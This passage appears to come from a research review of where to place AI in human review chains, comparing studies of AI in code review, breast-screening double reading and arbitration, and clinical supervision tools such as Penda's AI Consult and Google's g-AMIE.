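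Finding bugs of this kind takes tests or people. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught half of the 1,000 bugs before the code was merged. The best agent caught 79.6% of those bugs and 64.2% of the ones people had missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone. People would have found 102 bugs that the agent missed. The researchers chose the even split, so the proportions would differ in practice. The combined figure also assumes that people search as carefully when they can see the agent's comments, but the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues didn't seem to.

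People still review most agent-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. But that may not hold where managers push for more output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their throughput with AI. The reviewing load grew just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

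When an agent writes the code, the most important choice is who sees the AI reviewer's comments, and when. The agent can deal with the obvious ones before anyone reads the code. The person who asked for the change is well placed to judge the rest, because they know what the code was supposed to do, which an AI reviewer often has to guess. A second person could then review the change without seeing the comments, and concentrate on what agents handle badly, such as large mixed changes and bugs that depend on distant parts of the codebase. This would keep the second review independent of the AI's, but would duplicate some work. The suggestion is an inference from separate experiments, and a team could test it by planting bugs and counting how many survive under each arrangement.

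## Breast screening: AI as reader, second reader or aid to the final decision

Breast screening programmes can count many of the cancers their readers miss, because a missed cancer is often found within a few years, whereas a software team has to plant bugs to learn how many its reviewers miss. Researchers have also tried AI in almost every position in the screening process, sometimes testing several positions on the same set of women.

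### Two readers and an arbiter

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a breast X-ray, or mammogram, every three years. Two trained readers examine each woman's images, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that some centres send a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall. The arbiters then make the final decision.

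The first reader is the worker here and the second is the reviewer, although the second reader examines the images afresh instead of checking the first reader's work. Some services hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and others show it.

In Germany, both readers meet a third doctor in a "consensus conference", which discusses up to a quarter of all examinations (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*). The conference dismisses most of them. The programme recalls 41 of every 1,000 women and finds cancer in six.

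Arbiters see only the cases someone has flagged. They can dismiss a false alarm, or mistakenly dismiss a correct flag, but they can't catch a cancer that both readers missed. Any improvement in detection therefore has to start with the readers and then survive arbitration.

In breast screening, the detection rate is called *sensitivity*, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women whom screening does not flag. Some studies count only cancers that screening could reasonably have found, while others also count cancers that appeared years later. A sensitivity of 50% in one study may therefore be no worse than 90% in another.

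Much of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers combine readers' past decisions with an AI system's output on the same images and work out what would have happened. A simulation can cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms, but the researchers have to assume how people would have reacted to the AI. In a reader study, radiologists judge old cases with the AI's output in front of them, so their reactions are real but their judgments don't affect patients' care. Only live studies let the AI affect which women get further tests.

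### Which reader to replace

Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated three positions for a commercial AI system on the same 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark. The AI replaced the first reader, the second reader, or, in an arrangement called triage, both readers in the clearest cases. Under triage, women with a low AI score would get the all-clear without anybody reading their images, those with a very high score would go straight to further tests, and the usual two readers would examine the half in between.

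| Arrangement | Human readings | Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | Sensitivity | Share of cases sent to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | – | 6.03 | – | – |
| AI replaces the first reader | −48.8% | 6.09 | No significant change | +0.99 points |
| AI replaces the second reader | −48.7% | 5.91 | −1.58 points | +1.22 points |
| AI triage | −49.7% | 6.14 | +1.33 points | −0.88 points |

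Replacing the second reader with AI would have meant about 30 fewer cancers detected over the study's four years. The AI and its threshold were the same as when it replaced the first reader, so the difference must come from the human reader who remained. That was the first reader, and in this region first readers were less experienced than second readers and did worse on every measure of accuracy.

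The order of reading did not affect the result, because the two readers worked independently. The lesson for another programme is to keep the more accurate reader, whether that person reads first or second. Where a service pairs its readers without regard to experience, replacing either one should give about the same result. The simulation also leaves out a longer-term risk that junior readers may get less of the practice they need to become senior readers if AI takes over their work.

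Triage performed best, probably in part because women with very high scores skipped arbitration, so nobody could overrule the AI. But Danish guidelines don't allow a programme to replace both readers, and Elhakim and colleagues consider replacing the first reader the feasible option for now. They also chose some of the AI's thresholds on the same screenings they used to test it, which tends to make the results look better than they should.

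Another assumption may matter more. When the AI disagreed with a reader on a case that had never gone to arbitration, the researchers had to simulate the arbiter's decision. They assumed arbiters would be as accurate on these cases as they had been on disagreements between two people.

### When the second reader sees the AI's marks

Reading order matters if the second reader can see what the first one marked. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a reader study with cases from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists were the second readers and made the final decision. For each case, the study randomized whether the first reading came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which.

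The team had set the AI to catch about as many cancers as the human first readers, which made it raise many more false alarms.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI as first reader, alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| Final decision after an AI first reading | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologists as first readers, alone | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after a radiologist's first reading | 90.7% | 83.6% |

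Second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms but added few cancers to those it had found, fewer than they added after a colleague's reading. Perhaps the AI's marks drew their attention away from the rest of the image, though the study didn't test this. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

Unlike the Greek teachers, who deferred to an algorithm's grades, the second readers did not defer to the AI. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Most of that advantage came from correcting false alarms. Knowing who had done the first reading also raised the share of errors that second readers corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But this extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's lower specificity, and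 final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading, compared with 85.0% after a human one.

More than a third of these women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. In a normal screening population, the radiologists would have recalled an estimated 17% to 21% of all women, far more than any screening programme mentioned here. The study is better evidence of how second readers treat an AI's marks than of how many cancers a programme would find. The study also had no arbiter.

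### What arbiters do with the AI's flags

An NHS project shows how far a simulation can diverge from what arbiters do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google AI system on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services, simulating its use in place of the second reader. Before arbitration, the reader and the AI together flagged 17.7% to 20.2% more cancers than two human readers had, depending on the services' arbitration rules. They flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that those readers had flagged.

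Warren and colleagues then asked people to arbitrate. They started with 50,000 women from two London centres, and 45,602 remained after exclusions, mostly for images that the AI couldn't process. The human arm used the two original readers' opinions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs under each centre's usual rules, arbitrated all 8,732 cases that needed it across the two arms. They saw the AI's marks on the images, along with any earlier mammograms.

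The women's records covered 39 months after the screening, which let the team look for cancers that screening might have caught earlier. Some of these were *interval cancers*, which surface between one screening and the next, and others came to light at the next round. The published percentages give the following numbers of women with cancer whom each arm flagged before arbitration and recalled after it:

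| When doctors originally found the cancer | Human arm: before → after | AI arm: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself (352 women) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between screenings (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next screening (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| All (723) | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm was ahead by 70 cancers. Afterwards it was ahead by nine, which could easily be chance.

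The AI arm flagged 32.4% of interval cancers before arbitration and recalled 8.8% after it. The human arm flagged 15.4% and recalled 5.9%. The 32.4% includes women whom the human first reader flagged, and the AI on its own flagged 27%. Even the 27% overstates how well the AI located cancers, because a flag counted as correct if the woman had cancer anywhere. The AI marked the right spot in only 16% of interval cancers.

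The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. An arbiter who looked at the marked area and saw nothing wrong was right about that area. In another 24 cases, though, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbiters still dismissed it. In 20 more it had marked the cancer along with at least one harmless area. (The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one of them.)

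Earlier mammograms may explain part of this. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI doesn't use earlier images, but an arbiter can see that a shadow hasn't changed in three years, which is a good but not always sufficient reason to ignore it. The AI also gave only a box, with no reasons or score, so the arbiters had little to check, as with the unexplained warnings in the OpenAI critique experiments. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before.

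When the arbiters overruled the AI, they were usually right. They rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken recalls, or 74%. But they also rejected 80 of its roughly 105 correct flags on women whose cancers surfaced later, or about 76%. The two rates were similar, so arbitration did little to distinguish these difficult cases from healthy women. It did much better on cancers that the original screening had found, where the arbiters overruled only 13 correct flags.

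Final sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The study was designed to show that the AI arm was no more than five points worse on either measure, and the results met that margin comfortably. Both sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, some of which nobody could have seen on the original images.

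The benefit was in workload. The AI halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction was 46% when the women whose images it couldn't process are included. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues put the overall saving in reading time at 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. On that assumption, their published counts give a saving of about 34%, and Kelly and colleagues calculated 32% for the larger set of services.

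A reader that makes different mistakes should be expected to disagree more often. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that another AI system disagreed with the first reader more often than the second human reader did, even when it recalled the same number of women. It missed some cancers that people had caught, and it flagged some that would only surface later. Those differences make an AI useful as a second reader, but arbiters have to resolve them. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so the AI may save time for some staff and add work for others.

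A Swedish live trial suggests that arbiters hold an AI's flags to a higher standard than a colleague's. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion considered every case that any of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what happened to the flags:

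| Who flagged the case | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The panel recalled a third as many women flagged only by the AI as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet found twice as many cancers among them. It also trusted agreement between two radiologists more than agreement between a radiologist and the AI, although only 2.5% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis when two radiologists had agreed, compared with 25% when a radiologist and the AI had. Given such a large gap, the panel could probably have found more cancers with the same number of recalls by giving more weight to the AI and less to the radiologists, although it may have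 been good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered. Women whom the panel decided not to recall had no further tests, so the trial can't show how many cancers it missed.

When AI replaces the second reader, the arbiters' training may therefore matter as much as the AI's accuracy. Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbiters the type of abnormality the AI has marked and its confidence level, letting the AI use earlier images, and giving arbiters feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. They have not tested whether any of these changes would lead arbiters to keep more of the correct flags.

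### An extra reading after two people

AI can look for missed cancers among the women whom the usual process has cleared, without replacing any reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which did this in live screening in Aberdeen. Two people read each of 10,889 women's images without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against a recall but the AI's result favoured one, two or three senior readers reviewed the images with the AI's marks visible.

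The AI flagged 1,345 women in this way. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra reading raised detection by 10.4%, and it raised recalls by 11.3%. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as for routine recalls at the centre.

About nine in ten reviews took a minute or less, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that earlier images showed no notable change. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the arbiters decided against recall. The AI's flag prompted a second group of people to reach a different decision about the same images.

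The senior readers in Aberdeen rejected 96% of the flags they saw, so they trusted the AI little more than the London arbiters did. But they were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as obviously suspicious ones, which may have helped. Two people had also already cleared the women they reviewed, so every cancer they found was an additional one. In the London study, the AI had to make up for the loss of a human reader before it could add anything. The two studies used different AI systems, and the Aberdeen team doesn't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how many of the 1,290 rejected flags were cancers.

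De Vries and colleagues also simulated offsetting the work of the extra reading by having the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. Combined with the live extra reading, this would have kept all 11 additional cancer detections and left the recall rate roughly unchanged. It would have cut human readings by 31% if one person did the extra review, or by 19% if three did. However, only the extra reading was tested live. First readers who knew that they might be the only person to look at an image could become more or less careful, and the simulation did not include any such change.

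In a German live study, AI led to more extra recalls for each extra cancer found than it did in Aberdeen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes sending every case the AI rated as high-risk to the consensus conference, along with the cases that either of two human readers had flagged. Among 15,356 women, this raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, but it also raised the number of conference cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. About one in 15 of the extra recalls found a cancer, compared with one in five in Aberdeen.

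Lehnen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one reader instead of joining both. It would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls and half the human readings. Keeping the second person would have found roughly five more cancers, but required over 15,000 more readings and 134 more recalls. The numbers are too small to be sure of the difference, but a programme short of readers might reasonably use their time elsewhere.

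The type of extra cancer the AI finds also matters. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that people found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, classed 93% of the extra cancers in their simulation as high-risk. But their records contained only cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed, while a live study can also find cancers that might never have caused trouble.

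### Scores for the arbiter

AI could instead help arbiters dismiss false alarms. Kerschke and colleagues examined this using the records of 2,257 women whom a German consensus conference had recalled between 2011 and 2013. An AI system scored each suspicious area, and the researchers asked what would have happened if the programme had acted only on areas that the AI gave a visible score.

The rule would have prevented 30.1% of the false recalls, sparing about 600 women further tests. Sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, because the rule would also have dismissed 17 of the 295 cancers that the conference had caught, or one for about every 35 women spared. Seven of the 17 were very early cancers that had not begun to spread into the surrounding tissue. Twelve of the 17 involved calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. The trade-off was better for lumps, where sensitivity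 would have fallen only from 98.5% to 97.1%.

This, too, was a simulation. The AI's cut-off replaced the conference's decision to recall, and no arbiter saw the scores. A doctor who used the score as one piece of evidence might have kept some of the 17, or might have dropped other correct recalls because of it. For about a quarter of the cancers, the AI hadn't marked the area unprompted, so an arbiter would have had to click on it to find out whether it had a score.

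The records also contain only women whom the conference had recalled, so the study could only measure how well the AI removes recalls. It couldn't show whether arbiters who saw a score would have recalled women whose cancers they were inclined to dismiss, which was the larger problem in London. A score might help there if it let arbiters distinguish the AI's strong flags from its weak ones.

### Letting AI decide how many people read

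The largest randomised trial in the field, MASAI in Sweden, used AI in two ways. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Unlike in the Danish simulation of triage, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, and no woman was sent for further tests based on the AI's output alone.

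The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The rise in false alarms was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller gain in detection that was not statistically significant.

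The final results, which appeared in January 2026, address the question that detection figures leave open: whether finding more cancers at screening means that fewer surface afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the following:

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
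| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore met its main goal of showing that the AI system was not much worse, but it did not show that the system prevents interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

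That rise needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, so it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even ones that would have stayed harmless for years. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next round. Some may have been worth treating early, but others may never have needed treatment. The AI arm also had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

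MASAI tested a whole system, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the choice of who got two readers. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, provides some separate evidence for the marks. AI support raised detection by 13.8% without a significant change in recalls. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, because they were designed to answer different questions. The studies used different AI systems, in different positions and different countries. No live trial has randomly assigned women to have the AI replace the first reader, replace the second or advise the arbiter.

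The argument for MASAI's design is that radiologists see the AI's findings while forming their own opinion of the images. In London, the arbiters received the AI's findings as another reader's opinion, with no explanation available. That difference could explain some of the contrast between the results, but this is a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

AI saves radiologists time, but only a limited amount. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading every screening mammogram in Norway in 2024 took 6.5 person-years, about 9% of the working time of the radiologists involved. Halving that would free roughly three full-time radiologists nationwide. Britain is preparing its own trial, EDITH. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes it in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more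 radiologists.

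## Clinics and hospitals: help for the treating clinician or the supervising doctor

A senior doctor who signs off on a trainee's patient may never have met that patient, whereas the two readers of a mammogram look at the same images. The trainee, or a nurse practitioner, questions and examines the patient and often starts treatment. The senior doctor approves the plan later, often from the notes. An AI tool can help either of them, but they have different information and different chances to act on it.

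### How doctors supervise

American nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients without having trained as doctors. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes three levels of oversight by doctors. Some of these clinicians practise independently. Others have a written agreement with a doctor, who may review their charts or prescriptions. The rest work under the direct supervision of a doctor, who delegates specific tasks and watches more closely. The details vary between states, professions and even individual doctors, so a result from one clinic may not hold in another.

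The treating clinician is the worker here, and the supervising doctor is a reviewer, or closer to an auditor if they read the charts only after treatment. Supervisors of trainees also have to teach, so the number of errors they catch isn't the only measure of their work.

### What consultants find in the morning

At a large teaching hospital in Nottingham, trainee radiologists report emergency scans overnight, and other doctors treat patients based on those reports. In the morning, a consultant (a senior specialist) reviews each scan. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, counted the changes consultants made to the reports on 993 CT and MRI scans over three weeks in 2022.

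| Difference between trainee and consultant | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 849 | 85.5% |
| Minor, no effect on urgent treatment | 88 | 8.9% |
| Significant, could have changed treatment but lasting harm unlikely | 38 | 3.8% |
| Major, would change treatment and might affect the long-term outcome | 18 | 1.8% |

Consultants disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, and 5.6% had a discrepancy that could have altered treatment, which is between two and three reports a night. More senior trainees did no better than junior ones, perhaps because they took the harder scans, but there were only 11 trainees. Dean and colleagues checked the records two years later and found no documented harm to any of the patients, possibly because consultants had corrected the reports within hours.

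These figures aren't detection rates, because nobody had a list of the right answers. A consultant can miss what the trainee missed, and some of the corrections may have been wrong.

In 45 of the 56 more serious discrepancies, the trainee hadn't mentioned the finding, and in the other 11 had mentioned but misjudged it. The consultants could catch both kinds because they opened the images themselves. If they had read only the trainees' reports, they would have had little chance of catching the 45 omissions.

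### Warnings during the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and then treat patients alone. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A supervisor reading the notes that evening might also have thought to check his heart, but the boy would already have gone home.

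The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, it checked what she had written so far but left every decision to her. A green tick meant it found no problems. A yellow bell marked advice she could ignore, and a red pop-up required her to acknowledge a serious problem before she continued.

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. So even help for the treating clinician can come minutes too late.

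Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. The team came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published results for the main seven-week period imply roughly these error rates:

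| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

History-taking improved most, and a supervisor working from the notes is least able to repair that part. But the panel judged only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, clinicians using the tool wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues', so some of the improvement may come from writing down questions they would have asked anyway. The ratings were also noisy, since pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

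The tool did much less by itself. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda ran the software silently for the clinicians without access, so it could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda then had managers and respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate in the coached group fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

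The reductions in the table therefore come from an AI tool for the worker combined with closer supervision, and the supervisors relied on a measure that the same tool produced. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings, since the share of their visits in which the first check of any part came up red fell from 45% to 35%. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

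Clinicians who use AI advice can accept harmful recommendations along with good ones. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda's clinicians used an earlier version that gave advice on request. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. But the AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. That is more than one harmful recommendation added for every two risks removed, even though the clinicians didn't accept everything and left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. A supervisor without the tool might have caught some of the 67.

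### Whether patients did better

In follow-up calls about eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the patients whose clinicians didn't have it. Korom and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance, and most patients hadn't answered the call.

A later trial mainly examined patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment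 probably reverses the direction because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

Expert raters again preferred the records written with AI, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher for those records. Although the records improved, patients showed no measurable improvement.

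One reason may be that most people with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician does. In the earlier study, raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the trial, treatment failed for only one patient in 50. Most of what the raters called errors must cause no harm within two weeks, or too little to count as a treatment failure. Some may cause harm later, as an untreated heart defect would.

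Clinicians also often didn't take the advice. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% in part, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to see what it did in routine care. Supervisors who followed up on unresolved red warnings might have made a difference, as they seem to have in the earlier study, but no trial has tested whether that would help patients.

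### Do juniors or consultants gain more?

An organisation that can't give everyone a tool might give it to the least experienced people. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) compared the gains across experience levels at a hospital in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. A month after finishing, they read the same images again with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas and scored the risk.

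| Readers | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents (trainees) | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The residents' gains were statistically significant, but the consultants' gain was not. No group raised more false alarms with AI. But on the study's main measure, which combines cancers found and false alarms across all possible cut-offs, no group improved significantly. Everyone read without AI first, so some of the gain may come from practice. With only four consultants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit to them.

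The residents with AI still found fewer cancers than the consultants without it, so a hospital would gain more by having a consultant read the images than by giving a resident the tool. When a consultant also checks the resident's reading, it matters less who gets the AI. If their misses were unrelated and either of them could flag a cancer, a junior resident and a consultant would together miss 13.6 cancers in 100 without AI. They would miss 12.1 if only the resident had the tool and 12.7 if only the consultant did. In practice their misses will overlap, and the AI may mostly help the resident find cancers that the consultant would have spotted anyway.

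### A doctor signs off on an AI's interview

Google has tested having an AI system do the junior clinician's part of the work under a doctor's supervision. Its research system AMIE interviews patients by text. A restricted version, g-AMIE, takes the patient's history without offering a diagnosis or personal advice, then writes up the case for the supervising doctor.

The doctor works in what Vedadi and colleagues call a "clinician cockpit". The left of the screen shows the full transcript of the interview. The middle shows a note in the standard medical format, which covers the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The right shows a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient isn't waiting on the line, so the doctor can do this at any time.

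The team tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a doctor with about five years of practice or less. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience then supervised the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results.

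| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE's cases came out best, but the supervisors don't seem to be the reason. Their edits improved its list of diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The plans were more mixed. Edits tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was already good, and to improve its advice on follow-up. Overall, the panel saw no significant improvement in either the diagnoses or the plans. It considered the supervisor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In most of the others, it thought the supervisor hadn't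 edited the message properly.

The supervisors helped more when the interviewer was human, just as the code reviewers helped weaker programmers more than strong ones. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better.

The supervisors were still useful. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added advice about when to seek urgent care, which the raters may not have given credit for. The cases weren't set in any particular clinic, so a supervisor and a rater could reasonably disagree about which tests were available. Some of the edits were meant for other readers, such as the next clinician or billing staff. The main reason to have a supervisor is to stop rare, dangerous mistakes, and 60 cases are too few to show whether one would.

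Doctors spent about 40% less time supervising g-AMIE than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Supervising g-AMIE took slightly longer than supervising the human interviewers, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews afterwards, supervisors said editing was mentally demanding.

The comparison with human clinicians is less informative than it looks. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025), Stutz and Harris say the workflow was designed around the AI and probably makes clinicians look much worse than they are. None of the clinicians had practised this workflow, and doctors in particular learn to ask questions with a diagnosis in mind and to discuss that diagnosis with the patient.

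More importantly for deciding where to put AI help, the study can't show how much the cockpit helped supervisors, because all of them used it. None of the human interviewers had AI help with their notes, so a nurse practitioner with an AI assistant might have produced cases as good as g-AMIE's.

### What a supervisor can't see in the notes

The main weakness of this kind of supervision is that a doctor who works from someone else's summary can't see what it leaves out. In one case, the patient had mentioned pain in the upper right of the abdomen. g-AMIE left this out of the note and listed an inflamed gallbladder, which typically causes pain there, as less likely. The note would have looked consistent to anyone who didn't know about the pain.

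That supervisor could have found the mention of pain in the transcript. All ten doctors who helped design the cockpit wanted it to include the transcript for reasons like this. But reading every transcript in full takes up the time the arrangement is supposed to save, and a doctor who sees a tidy note has little reason to check the transcript.

A supervisor can't tell from the transcript whether a patient has a warning sign that nobody asked about. Each of the 60 cases came with a list of ten warning signs that an interviewer might ask about. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 52% and 40%. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't need to ask about all ten. But if a supervisor wanted to know about a sign that was left out, her only option in this study was to ask for another consultation. Supervisors said they would have liked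 to call the patient, order a test or send the patient straight to emergency care.

An AI that checks the notes also misses whatever the clinician leaves out of them. In three of the 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the first Penda study, the tool couldn't have helped because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. But a tool working during the visit can often prompt the clinician to ask for missing details while the patient is still there.

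An AI tool would therefore probably help supervisors more by comparing the note with the transcript and listing important questions that nobody asked than by writing a smoother summary. The comparison would work well only if the tool didn't miss the same things as the AI that wrote the note. None of these studies tested such a tool.

### Watching every conversation

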